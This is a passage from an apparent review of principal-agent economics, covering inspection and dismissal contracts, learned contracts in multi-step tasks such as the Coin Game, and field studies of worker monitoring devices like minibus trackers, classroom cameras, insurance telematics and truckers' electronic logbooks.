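Random inspections should be cheaper, but they leave the principal with no best contract. The principal could inspect one success in a hundred, pay about 179c if the inspector is satisfied, and pay nothing for all the other successes. The agent's expected pay would still be 1.14c, and inspections would cost almost nothing. Inspecting one success in a thousand and paying proportionally more would be cheaper still, and the principal could always save more by inspecting less often. These contracts are also impractical, since nearly every successful agent goes unpaid and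 few principals could afford the prize.

Garbuz and colleagues therefore consider two restrictions. Under the first, an inspection can only reduce the agent's pay. If an inspection costs c, the principal does best to offer 2.04c for a success, inspect 56 percent of successes, and withhold the payment if the inspector is dissatisfied. Pay and inspections together come to 1.90c, compared with 1.94c if she inspects every success and 2c if she inspects none. Random inspection can therefore help under this restriction even when the agent has only two actions, although the computer experiments in *Clause for Concern* suggested that it doesn't help in the two-action case.

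Under the second restriction, the principal can't commit to how often she will inspect, so she has to be willing to inspect when the time comes. In the plan just described she isn't willing, because an inspection costs her c and, since she expects that the agent has worked, has only a 20 percent chance of saving her the 2.04c payment. In an example with three actions, Garbuz and colleagues find that random inspection lowers the total cost from 6.6 to 6.375 under the first restriction and to 6.315 under the second.

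### Checks, lighter work and dismissal

Many employers pay a fixed wage and use checks to decide whether someone keeps the job. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a visa officer who must work to find out whether an applicant qualifies, and who may favour one decision regardless of the evidence. The immigration authority can pay to check a file, lighten his workload or dismiss him. Checks are always accurate, and an officer who fails one loses his job.

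Consider first an officer without a bias. He works if

chance of a check × discounted value of keeping the job ≥ cost of effort.

Suppose the agent's wage is 1 per period, effort costs him 0.5, and he values each period 10 percent less than the one before. If he has to work forever, the job is worth 5 to him, so the authority has to check him with probability 0.5/(0.9 × 5), or about 11 percent. If the authority instead promises that he can keep the wage without working once he has passed four checks, the job is worth more to him, so he has more to lose by shirking.

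| Checks still to pass | Value of the job to the officer | Chance of a check needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 5.00 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 5.16 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 5.71 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 6.67 | 5.6% |

Ahmadzadeh calls this effect "snowballing". A single promise reduces the number of checks at every earlier stage, while the authority bears the loss from idleness only at the end. The authority therefore always gains by promising some relief from work, even when checks are cheap, though the officer must then pass more of them first. An authority that can't commit to its promises can offer only a lighter load, because it would dismiss an officer who never worked.

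If the benefit the officer expects from indulging his bias exceeds his cost of effort, the authority eventually dismisses him, even if he has always done his job properly. Suppose he likes to refuse visas, and most applicants qualify. The authority then checks only refusals. Each approval improves his standing and each unchecked refusal lowers it, so a long enough run of unchecked refusals leads to dismissal, even if they were all correct. If the authority could vary his pay, it would use neither dismissal nor lighter work.

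The results depend on checks never being wrong. If a check in the example were right only 90 percent of the time and the authority made no promise of idleness, the authority would have to check the officer in about 16 percent of periods. It would also wrongly dismiss a hard-working officer after 63 periods on average.

### Three uses of a record

A principal can use a record to settle payment, to learn about the agent or to decide whom to keep. For payment, a record has to exist by payday and both sides have to accept it, but the principal needn't learn anything from it. Holmström points out that the best contract looks as if she were inferring from the evidence whether the agent worked, although in the model she already knows he did, because the contract gives him reason to. The evidence still matters because it would probably have looked different if he had shirked.

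A record can be used for learning even if it arrives after the agent is paid, as a survey might. In the running example, the principal needs 17 outcomes to tell an agent who works from one who shirks with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way, but only three entries from the accurate log. As with the survey, only a persistent agent has much reason to falsify the log.

When a principal decides which agents to keep, the decision can both use what the principal has learned about them and give them a reason to work. Ahmadzadeh describes a 2024 model by Dhruva Bhaskar in which the principal first uses monitoring to screen out unsuitable agents, who shirk and get caught, and then to keep the others working. An agent can be much more tempted to forge the record when it decides whether he keeps his job than when it only settles payment for one job. If the visa officer fails a check, he loses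 a job worth 4.5 to him, nine times the cost of a period's effort.

### Learning how accurate the record is

These models leave out how the principal learns what the record is worth. Holmström's model, the rest of the classical theory and the inspection models all take the probabilities as known. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) lets the principal choose how to use the evidence about an AI agent, but treats the technology that produces that evidence as fixed.

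The hardest number to learn is how often the log reads "worked" when the agent shirks. If the contract gets him to work, the principal sees only unforged logs, which read "worked" 90 percent of the time in every row of the forgery table. Paying nothing for a while to see what the log shows when he shirks would mislead her, because he has no reason to forge a log that doesn't affect his pay. She would measure a rate of 10 percent and set the payment too low once it depended on the log.

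The principal would do better to test the log while the agent's pay depends on it, using the success rate to check whether he is working. Suppose forgery succeeds a quarter of the time. If she pays 1.5c for a success with a log that reads "worked", the agent shirks and 40 percent of jobs succeed, but at 1.7c he works and 80 percent succeed. If she knows c, she can calculate how often a shirker's log reads "worked" from the payment at which he switches.

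This search is manageable because she varies only one payment. If she set a separate payment for each combination of outcome and log entry, she would have four outcomes to learn about instead of two. She could then need 10,000 times as many rounds to reach an average loss of 0.01, ignoring constants and using the rate established in the third section.

The agent may also get better at forging his log after the principal has settled on a payment. He would then go back to shirking while the log still looked genuine, and she would need about 17 more outcomes to be reasonably sure that he was shirking.

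## Tasks with many steps: models and simulations

A long task, such as writing a large program, involves many choices, and each choice affects what the agent can do next. Computer scientists usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. The task is always in one of a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which gives him a positive or negative reward and determines how likely each next state is. Those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

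*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* models a principal who can't see the agent's actions. In each state, she offers a contract that covers only that step, and the outcome leads to the next state. The multi-step model of Wu and colleagues is similar, except that their principal learns each action after paying the agent.

### A two-step example

The paper illustrates the model with a two-step task in which each step ends in one of two outcomes, left or right. Left is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal and right is worth nothing. The agent can make an effort, which costs 0.8 and produces left nine times in ten, or do nothing, which produces left one time in ten. The second step takes place in a left state or a right state, depending on the first outcome, but the agent has the same choices in both.

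The solution starts from the second step. If the principal pays b for left, the agent works when 0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. At b = 1, he keeps 0.1 and she earns 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. This is true in both states, so in the first step he doesn't care which state comes next, and she has to pay 1 in that step too. Over the two steps, she earns 1 and he earns 0.2.

She could earn slightly more by threatening to pay nothing in the right state. The agent would then lose 0.1 by reaching it, so a payment of 0.9 would be enough to make him work in the first step, and her expected profit would rise to 1.04. But even an agent who works ends up in the right state one time in ten. She can still earn 0.5 there by offering the usual contract, so he has no reason to believe the threat unless she can commit to it in advance. The paper therefore looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in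 which each side's plan is best from every state onwards, including states reached only through bad luck.

### Finding the equilibrium by turns

The paper's algorithm improves the agent's plan and the principal's plan in turn. It first finds the agent's best plan given the current contracts, including how he would respond to any other offer in the present state. It then finds the principal's best contracts given that plan, and repeats both steps.

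1. The contracts pay 1 for left in the left state and nothing in the right state, so the agent values the left state at 0.1 and the right state at 0.
2. Against this agent, the principal's best contracts pay 1 in both of the later states and 0.9 in the first step.
3. The agent now expects to gain 0.1 in either state, so 0.9 is no longer enough to make him work in the first step.
4. The principal raises the first payment to 1, and nothing changes after that.

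Each round settles one more step, beginning with the last, so the algorithm never needs more rounds than the task has steps.

In a task with no fixed end, it may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the principal offers 1.25 for effort in one state, because that is enough for an agent who expects no pay later. But once he expects the same offer every time he is in that state, he prefers to stay there, and she would have to pay about 1.65 to make him work. That is too expensive, so she offers nothing. He then stops expecting any pay, 1.25 looks like enough again, and the cycle repeats.

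The problem is much easier if the principal sees the actions. Starting from no pay, the algorithm then finds the equilibrium in one round, whether or not the task has a fixed end. The principal only has to compensate the agent for what he loses by taking the action she wants. This leaves his prospects as they were without a contract, so later pay never changes which action he prefers now.

### Learning contracts for random projects

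When nobody knows the probabilities, the paper replaces the exact calculations with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the value of each action in each state, including later rewards. One neural network stores these estimates for the principal and another stores them for the agent. A linear program like the one in the first section still computes the principal's contracts, but it also includes what the agent expects to gain in later states.

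The researchers tested this on a simulated project with ten stages and 1,023 possible states. In every state, effort produced the good outcome nine times in ten and no effort produced it one time in ten, while the cost of effort and the value of the outcome varied at random. They ran the method five times on each of three such projects, with 160,000 steps of experience (16,000 complete projects) per run. They tested the resulting contracts on an agent who always chose his exact best response. The principal's profit came within about 2 percent of the equilibrium, although she aimed for the right action in only about 90 percent of states. Her mistakes were probably in states that projects seldom reach, or where the actions are worth nearly the same.

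The contracts in this experiment depend only on outcomes, but training them requires much more information. The linear program uses the agent's own estimates of what each action is worth to him, and the training data record every action and its cost. If the outcome probabilities are unknown, the method learns them by matching outcomes to the actions that produced them. The principal thus knows more during training than one who only sees each action after paying. A company could arrange this with a simulated agent or software it trains itself, but hardly with an outside contractor. The paper suggests ways to learn contracts without the agent's private estimates but doesn't test them. It finds that contracts learned with full access can keep working after the access ends, provided that the real agent has the same costs and options as the one in training.

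### Extra payments to guard against error

Small errors in a contract can be expensive here too. In the second step of the left/right example, paying 0.99 instead of 1 makes the agent stop working, and the principal's profit in that step falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. The paper's remedy, called nudging, is to pay slightly more than the estimates require.

Suppose each estimate of what an action is worth to the agent may be wrong by 0.02. To allow for errors in both estimates, the contract must make effort worth 0.04 more to the agent than the alternative. Effort raises the chance of left by 0.8, so the principal adds 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 to the payment for left, which costs her 0.045 on average. If effort raised that chance by only 0.1, she would have to add 0.4. This protection costs little only when the outcome is good evidence of effort, as it was in the simulated projects. The contracts for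 those projects worked well even without the added payment.

### The Coin Game

The paper's larger test is the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 from a coin of his own colour and 0.2 from one of the other colour. Their total is highest when each takes only his own colour, but selfish players take both. The principal wants to raise that total while paying as little as possible, so she recommends a move to each player and pays those who follow it. Because she sees the moves and pays for them directly, the game tests learning in a complicated task, not learning when actions are hidden.

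The researchers trained the principal on a 7 × 7 grid with games of 50 steps, then fixed her policy and trained new players from scratch, without giving her access to their estimates. The new players earned about as much in total as fully cooperative ones. They followed her recommendations in 80 to 90 percent of states, and she paid them just over 30 percent of the total. When the researchers spent the same amount on a flat percentage bonus, the players earned much less, because the bonus was too large in some states and too small in others.

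A 3 × 3 grid with games of 20 steps should have been easier. The principal's policy again looked nearly perfect in training, but with new players it did no better than the flat bonus, a problem that tests on the training players alone would have missed. The new players had found strategies that earned them 5 to 10 percent more than following her advice. When the researchers added extra payments worth 10 percent of the total, the players reached the cooperative level.

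### When each side sees part of the state

In the models so far, both sides see the current state. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) lets each side see something the other doesn't. At every step, the agent reports what he sees. The principal combines this with her own information and recommends an action, and then both act. The agent may lie in his report or ignore the recommendation.

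Suppose a dispatcher knows which parcels are urgent, and a courier knows which roads are icy. Neither can choose the best route alone, so they can both gain by sharing what they know. But a courier who dislikes a road may report ice that isn't there. If the dispatcher finds out that evening, she can give him a worse route the next day. Her choice then depends on what he did the day before, even if the parcels and roads are the same.

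This is why the best policy in the model has to depend on history. If both outcomes in the left/right example led to the same state, the principal could carry out her threat only by remembering which outcome had occurred. Gan and colleagues assume that she can commit to such punishments in advance.

The number of possible histories grows very quickly with the number of steps. If each step can go in ten ways, a ten-step task has ten billion histories. Gan and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the last step and calculating which pairs of future payoffs the principal can bring about, one for her and one for the agent. To reward or punish the agent for what he has done, she picks a different pair. The algorithm runs in a reasonable time and finds a policy as close to the best one as she likes. If she doesn't know how likely each next state is, a learning version has regret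 of about T^(2/3) over T repetitions of the whole task.

These results require both sides to learn the full history after each step, including the true state and the agent's action. Without this, the problem is intractable in general, even if the principal sees everything and only the agent lacks information. The dispatcher would therefore need to know which roads the courier took and which were icy. A tracker in the van could show her his route, but she would need another way to find out where the ice was.

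### What a mid-project check is worth

A principal who cannot observe the agent's actions can often still see how far the work has progressed. In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) calculate what seeing this progress is worth in a two-stage task whose value to the principal depends only on the final outcome.

In one example, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. The student can prepare for a halfway presentation at a cost of 1.8, which gives him a 90% chance of passing. If he doesn't prepare, he always fails. If he passes, the program is certain to work. If he fails, it has a 10% chance of working, or 80% if he does more work at a further cost of 2.

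| What the teacher pays | Her expected profit |
|---|---|
| 2.22 if the program works | 2.53 |
| 2 for a pass and 0.1 if the program works | 2.66 |
| 2 for a pass only | 2.75 |

The first row shows the best contract that depends only on the final outcome, and the second shows the one that Zhang and Fang use. The teacher does even better if she drops the bonus for a working program. An idle student's program sometimes works, but an idle student never passes the presentation, so a pass is better evidence of early effort. If she pays only for a pass, her expected payment exactly covers the student's cost.

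The principal can also use the check to decide whether to stop the project. In a second example, success is worth 10 to an employer. Early effort costs the worker 8 and leads to a good interim review 99 percent of the time, after which success is certain. Without early effort the review is always bad, but the worker can then spend 4 to succeed 60 percent of the time, or do nothing and succeed 10 percent of the time. If the employer pays only for success and never ends the project early, she earns at most 1.2 on average, by giving up on early effort. If she promises 8.2 for success but ends the project after a bad review, the worker makes the early effort and the employer earns about 1.8 on average.

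But she has to commit to this rule. After a bad review, the worker would still spend 4 for a 60 percent chance of 8.2, and the employer would expect to earn about 1.1 by letting him continue. Her threat to stop therefore has the same weakness as in the left/right example. Paying about 8.08 for a good review, with no bonus for success, would avoid this problem and earn her about 1.9.

Zhang and Fang also show that the check adds nothing if the final outcome always reveals which halfway state the project went through. If the halfway state depends only on luck, the principal gains nothing by paying the agent based on it, but she may still gain by stopping projects that have gone badly. If the state reveals the agent's first action, both methods can help, and in specially constructed cases the gain is many times her original profit. Neither method is always better.

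In all of these calculations the principal knows the probabilities and sees the halfway state accurately. If the student could pass by presenting someone else's program, paying for a pass would lose its value, just as paying based on a log does when the log is forged.

### A principal who pays for attention

Even an accurate record takes time to read. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) simulates a manager who incurs a penalty for using information, which rises with how closely her decisions follow what she observes. The penalty is zero if she pays everyone the same whatever they produce, and high if pay tracks output exactly.

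With one worker and one period, a higher cost of attention led the manager to offer flatter pay and earn less. The worker was sometimes better off as a result, but when the cost was high enough, the manager paid him almost nothing for any level of output. She also stopped paying attention at a lower cost if the worker chose his effort somewhat at random, because carefully designed incentives had less effect on him.

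A second simulation modeled a manager and four workers of different ability over several periods. The manager set each worker's hourly wage, and the worker then chose his hours and effort. Effort raised his output but not his pay for that period, so he exerted it mainly to look able and get a higher wage later, as in Holmström's model of career concerns. The manager saw hours and total output for free, but had to pay for information about each worker's output and effort.

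The two kinds of information had nearly opposite effects. When individual output was costly to observe, wages became more equal and higher on average. Profit fell and the workers gained overall, although the most able lost. When effort was costly to observe, each worker worked harder to seem more able. Because they all did this, the manager could still rank them correctly and wages hardly changed. Her profit rose and the workers were worse off.

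A cheap record of effort reduced this manager's profit, whereas the log in the last section saved the principal money. According to Mu and colleagues, the manager used the record to tell effort apart from ability, which took away the workers' reason to work hard. She would have gained by committing never to look at it, but within any one run she did better by looking, because the record helped her set the right wages. The record no longer reduced profit when individual output was also hard to see.

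### A principal with a short memory

In *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, Leitner and Wall (2021) simulate a principal who searches for the best linear contract over 20 periods. The outcome is the agent's effort times 50, plus luck. The principal doesn't know how luck is distributed or the full range of possible effort. In each period she compares her current target for effort with two random alternatives, picks the one that looks best, and offers the agent a share of the outcome that should induce it.

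To estimate luck, the principal assumes that the agent chose the effort she intended. If she aimed for an effort of 1, expecting an outcome of 50, and the outcome is 40, she concludes that bad luck reduced it by 10. But the agent may have chosen an effort of 0.8 and had no bad luck. She then averages her recent estimates to predict luck in the next period. The agent observes the actual luck after each period, but he also remembers only a limited number of periods.

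Leitner and Wall ran 108 versions of the model 700 times each. The table shows average effort in the last period, as a percentage of the best level under full information, for one middle setting of the search. The column headings give the typical size of luck relative to the best expected outcome.

| Periods that both sides remember | Luck 5% | Luck 25% | Luck 45% | Luck 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
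| 1 | 82 | 71 | 68 | 71 |
| 3 | 91 | 84 | 81 | 81 |
| All | 96 | 93 | 92 | 90 |

A longer memory helps at every level of luck. A principal with a short memory keeps changing her estimate of how much effort she can induce. When her target is close to that limit, a small change in the estimate can make the target look impossible, and she has to start again from a random point. Leitner and Wall call this the Sisyphus effect, after the figure in Greek myth whose boulder always rolled back down the hill.

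The agent also makes mistakes. When luck was most variable and both sides remembered one period, he worked harder than the full-information level about a fifth of the time, exceeding it by an average of 30 percent. With a full memory, he exceeded it about as often, but by an average of only 7 percent.

This principal gets fairly close to the best contract in 20 periods, while the theorems on learning from outcomes alone can require millions of rounds. But she starts out knowing how effort turns into output, how much effort costs the agent and how much he dislikes risk. The principals in those theorems don't know most of this.

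### From simulated agents to real ones

A simulation can show that a method fails, as the small Coin Game did, or that an effect can arise from a particular cause. Mu and colleagues could change the cost of observing effort alone, which would be nearly impossible in a real firm. But a good result may depend on details the researchers chose. For instance, every outcome in the random projects was strong evidence of effort, so they don't show how well the method would work if good and bad work usually looked alike.

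Researchers also choose how the simulated agents behave. Leitner and Wall's agent follows a fixed formula for the cost of effort, and the new players in the Coin Game learned by the same general method as those in training. A person might respond to the same contracts quite differently. Mu and colleagues warn against using their simulations for real decisions, and say that researchers could first fit such models to data on how people behave.

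In these simulations, information may be costly, noisy or soon forgotten, but nobody falsifies it. The simulations can therefore help a principal decide how much a trustworthy record would be worth to her, but not whether her existing record is trustworthy.

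## Field evidence from physical work

Minibus and truck drivers, unlike the simulated workers in the last section, can falsify a record of their work or shirk on whatever it leaves out. Several field studies have measured what happens when a device starts to record part of what drivers do. In some, pay changed at the same time or only certain drivers accepted the device, so not all of the effect comes from the recording.

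### Trackers in Nairobi's minibuses

Privately owned minibuses carry most commuters in Kenya. The owner of a bus sets a daily target, about $31 in Nairobi, and the driver keeps what is left of the fares. If he misses the target, she usually expects all of the day's takings and may not hire him again. She pays for repairs and fines, but she doesn't see how he drives or how much he collects.

This contract rewards the driver for working hard, but also for taking risks at the owner's expense. If he leaves his licensed route to avoid a traffic jam, he reaches the next passengers sooner, while the owner pays for the damage the rough road does to the bus.

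*Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021) describes a trial with 255 owners who each had a single minibus. The researchers put a tracker in every bus. For six months, 126 owners chosen at random could follow the data in a phone app, and the other 129 could not. Drivers in both groups heard only that the device would collect data for research, not whether the owner would see it. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from what the owners did with the data.

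The tracker logged location and acceleration every 30 seconds. An owner could use the app to see the bus's route, its mileage, how long the ignition had been on, and how often the driver had sped, braked sharply or turned sharply. The tracker couldn't count passengers, so the owner still didn't know how much the driver had collected in fares.

The final results appeared in *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024). The table gives the main effects as summarised in UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024).

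| Outcome | Effect of showing the owner the data |
|---|---|
| Daily target | About 5% lower |
| Driver's hours | About 10% longer |
| Driver's revenue | About the same |
| Repair costs | About 45% lower |
| Owner's profit | Almost 14% higher by the fourth month |

The small cut in the target is the least certain of these results, since it wasn't statistically significant in the 2021 version. In that version, drivers whose owners had the app also stayed about 400 metres closer to their licensed routes, and their buses jolted less. By the sixth month they were working nearly an hour and a half longer each day, in a trade where 14-hour days were already normal.

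The owners kept the target and used the tracker's record to demand a different style of driving. They didn't switch to paying fixed wages, since a driver on a fixed wage could pocket some of the fares and the tracker would not reveal it.

Theory suggests that much of what a principal saves by using a record comes out of the agent's surplus, and that may have happened here. Kelley and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimate that the job became worth $41 more to the owner and $31 less to the driver, who had valued it at $442 above his next best option. When they fit the model to more of the trial's results, they estimate that both sides gain. But that would mean drivers found the longer days less burdensome than the old ones, which the researchers consider unlikely.

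Even so, 98 percent of the drivers who answered a survey said they preferred to drive with the device. Schönholzer, quoted by UC Santa Cruz, explained that honest drivers had struggled to convince suspicious owners that they had done their job properly. The survey is weaker evidence than the trial. According to the 2021 version, only 60 percent of drivers answered it, and by then the second group of owners had also had the app for two months.

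The trial measures the effect of letting an owner see the tracker's record, including the effect of any changes she made in response. Every bus had a tracker, so the trial can't show whether drivers behave differently just because one is on board.

### Pay tied to the record

In *Monitoring Works*, Duflo and Hanna (2005) tested basing teachers' pay on recorded attendance in 120 one-teacher village schools in India. In 60 randomly chosen schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the time. The teacher's salary depended on how many days the photographs showed him at work.

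The researchers measured absence through unannounced visits to both groups of schools, so the result doesn't rely on the photographs. Teachers were absent 42 percent of the time in the comparison schools and 22 percent in the schools with cameras, so children in the schools with cameras had a teacher on about a third more days. When a school was open, the teacher was as likely to be teaching in one group as in the other. A year after the program began, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras, and children there were 40 percent more likely to gain admission to a regular school.

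The camera recorded only whether the teacher was there, so he could have posed for both photographs and done nothing in between. But the visits suggest that teachers who came also taught, which made attendance a good proxy for effort in this job.

The program introduced the camera and the new pay together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. In *Incentives Work* (2010), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan separated the two with a model. Pay didn't rise evenly with attendance, so the reward for one more day of work depended on how many days the teacher had already worked. They found that teachers responded strongly to this reward, and the response alone could explain the whole difference between the two groups of schools. On this evidence, the camera mattered because it made paying for attendance possible. The trial doesn't show whether the camera would have changed anything without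 the new pay.

*The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety* (Adego, Demeke and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study in Addis Ababa, comes closer to testing the effect of pay alone. The researchers put trackers in 50 minibuses whose drivers also worked to a daily target. The trackers sent an alert whenever a driver exceeded 70 kilometres an hour or braked suddenly. One group of drivers started each week with a bonus of 1,000 birr and lost 100 birr for each alert. A second group had no bonus, but the researchers posted each driver's weekly score in a group chat with the other drivers. A third group had only the tracker, and neither the drivers nor the owners saw its data.

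The bonus had no clear effect. The public scores may have cut alerts by one or two a week, but the sample was too small to be sure of either finding. Only about two-thirds of the 50 drivers were randomly assigned to their program, or roughly 11 per group. The design of the bonus may also have weakened it, because a driver with ten alerts by Wednesday had already lost the full 1,000 birr, so further speeding that week cost him nothing.

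### Records that drivers and firms choose to keep

Car insurers face a textbook hidden-action problem, and many now offer a device that records some aspects of how their customers drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large US insurer that invited new customers to plug one into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. Customers who agreed received an immediate discount of about 5 percent. After the monitoring period, the insurer adjusted their premiums according to a score, and the average driver gained a further discount of about 7 percent.

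To estimate how monitoring affected driving, Jin and Vasserman compared each driver's insurance claims during and after monitoring. They then subtracted the change over the same period among drivers who had never been monitored. Monitored drivers made about nine fewer claims per thousand in six months, a reduction of 23 percent. Monitoring lasted only 142 days on average, so the estimated reduction for a full six months is about 30 percent.

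In the first six months, monitored drivers made 14 fewer claims per thousand than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. More careful driving while the device was in the car accounted for nine of the 14, and safer drivers being more likely to sign up accounted for the other five. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have overstated how much monitoring changed people's driving.

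The device also helped the insurer learn how risky each driver was. In the six months after monitoring, the drivers with the best scores made 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and those with the worst scores made 40 percent more. But the drivers knew about the device and drove less carefully once it was removed. A driver who brakes gently for five months and then returns to his old habits leaves an accurate record of unusual behaviour. An insurer can allow for this by checking how each score relates to later claims, as Jin and Vasserman did.

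The 30 percent reflects more than recording, because drivers also expected a discount and received feedback such as beeps when they drove badly. It may also be too high for drivers in general. Between 10 and 20 percent of new customers completed the program, and those who refused the device may be less able to change how they drive.

Some risky driving may not respond to incentives at all. *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* uses behavioural data to study drivers who hold a phone at the wheel. This raises the chance of an accident, but drivers do it just as often when their insurance cover changes or when bad weather makes it more dangerous. Yet a single text message warning led to a lasting 15 percent reduction. Drivers were apparently not thinking about the risk, whereas the best-response model assumes that they weigh it and choose to accept it.

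Firms also choose whether to keep records, and the choice can change who owns the equipment. US trucking companies began installing on-board computers in the 1980s. Simple models recorded how a driver ran the truck, and more advanced ones also reported its location. Before that, a company could encourage a driver to treat a truck well by having him own it, since he then paid for the wear. Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, predicted that recording his driving would make this less necessary. They found that driver ownership fell as the computers spread, especially for long hauls, and that company drivers with a computer drove better than those without one.

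In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard examined how the computers affected whether shippers used their own trucks or hired a carrier between 1987 and 1997. Computer features that improved drivers' incentives led shippers to use their own trucks more. Features that helped dispatchers assign trucks to loads led them to hire carriers more, presumably because a carrier with many customers can fill an empty truck more easily.

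Companies chose whether to adopt these computers, so those that did may already have had better managers or more careful drivers. A change in ownership also changes who takes the job, since a person who wants to run his own truck may not want to drive someone else's. The studies are good evidence that a record can replace ownership as a source of incentives, but they can't show how any given driver would respond to being recorded.

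### The electronic logbook

Truckers in the United States may drive for only 11 hours before they must rest. For decades, they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device, which, according to the California Highway Patrol, synchronises with the engine to record driving time automatically. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

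In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) examined the effects of the federal mandate to install monitoring devices in trucks. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier, because the mandate changed little for them. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, violations of the hours limit fell by 43 percent among carriers with a single truck, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 percent.

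Small carriers' crashes didn't fall and may have risen. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the study's estimate for carriers with two to 20 trucks was a 9 percent increase. Elking (2022) also compared trends before and after the mandate and found no reduction in road deaths.

Scott and colleagues call the shift from one violation to another "offense displacement". FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* points to the fact that many truckers are paid by the mile. The mandate limited their hours but left them with the same incentive to cover distance. Suppose a driver used to drive for 12 hours at 60 miles an hour and record only 11. To cover the same 720 miles in 11 hours, he has to average more than 65 miles an hour. The device records his hours, but the regulator doesn't use it to police his speed.

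Not everyone accepts that speeding increased. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports an industry-wide analysis that found a dramatic fall in speeding violations after strict enforcement began in April 2018. The analyst didn't dispute the findings on crashes. He credited the fall to fleet-tracking systems that carriers had bought along with the logging devices, because these systems also measure speed. His evidence is weaker than that of Scott and colleagues because it has no control group and compares eight months that include winter with eight that include summer. Both findings could still be true, since drivers may have slowed down in fleets that recorded speed and sped up in small firms that recorded only hours.

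The electronic record did achieve its narrow purpose of reducing hours violations. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reports that the worst violations of the hours limit fell by about 36 percent soon after the mandate and by more than half once inspectors enforced it strictly. Freight markets give further evidence that drivers had been misreporting their hours in the paper logs. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices?* describes a study that found carriers had driven more when prices were high, and that the new devices curtailed this.

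The mandate is therefore a useful test of what a more accurate record does when pay stays the same. But the legal penalties attached to the record also became harder to avoid, so the study measures the combined effect of accurate records and enforcement.

### What the devices miss

All these devices recorded a proxy for the action that mattered. In Nairobi, the proxy for effort was the number of hours the ignition was on, though a driver can sit in a parked bus with the engine running. A sharp-braking alert may mean that the driver was following too closely or that a child ran into the road. Attendance worked well as a proxy for Indian teachers because those who came to school also taught. Driving hours were a poor proxy for American truckers because they could obey the hours limit and make up the time by driving faster.

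Technique is even harder to record. Two photographs can show that a teacher spent the day at school, but not whether he explained long division well. The researchers had to test the children to measure their learning, and test scores are an outcome that also depends on the children and on luck. Sensors can likewise detect little of a nurse's gentleness or a mechanic's judgement about whether a bolt is tight enough.

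Workers can also interfere with a record. The researchers in Nairobi installed the trackers under the dashboard to make tampering harder. An electronic logbook takes driving time from the engine, but when the truck is parked, the driver enters whether he is resting or loading. A driver who loads freight for three hours and records it as rest will start his next shift tired, though his log appears legal. The US rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015), therefore requires carriers to keep other evidence, such as receipts and dispatch records, so inspectors can check the driver's entries.

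Monitoring usually misses some people or equipment. The US mandate exempts trucks with engines from before 2000, and the University of Arkansas suggests that some firms might keep old trucks on the road for that reason. In the insurance program, 27 percent of the drivers who started monitoring didn't finish. Most of them left during a grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect, so bad drivers could leave before their record counted against them. Being missing from a voluntary record is therefore evidence about a person, though rather weak evidence here, because the drivers who left made about as many claims as those who never joined.

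Recording an agent's work also costs money, and reading the record takes time. Trackers already on sale in Kenya cost about $600, too much for most small owners. The researchers' version cost $125, which an owner could recover in less than three months. But owners have to look at the data to benefit from it, and about 30 percent of those with the app didn't check it every week.

Workers who have to record their own work have less time to do it. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, studied a German bakery chain whose staff had to fill in many checklists. The firm dropped two of the most time-consuming and least useful ones in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales in those stores rose by 2 to 3 percent and far fewer managers left, while mystery shoppers found no increase in problems. Staff already considered these two checklists a waste of time, so the result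 doesn't show that the chain would do better without any checklists.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need $93 to make up for being monitored, including the loss of privacy and the extra effort of driving carefully. This helps explain why so few accepted the device despite the discounts. Truckers, however, could not refuse monitoring. In *Monitoring invades truckers' privacy without boosting safety* (2022), Karen Levy of Cornell University argues that the biggest effect of the logging mandate was to make further surveillance by private firms easier. Once every truck had a device, companies could add other kinds of tracking to it, and some used the data to sell truckers things such as parking spaces.

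A principal can guard against several of these problems by checking the device's record against evidence from other sources. The researchers used repair bills in Nairobi, surprise visits in India, and insurance claims and crash reports in the United States. Without the crash reports, the logging mandate would have looked like a clear success. Surprise visits are the easiest of these checks for an ordinary employer to copy. They needn't be frequent, and they can cover work that no sensor records.

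### Robots and automated vehicles

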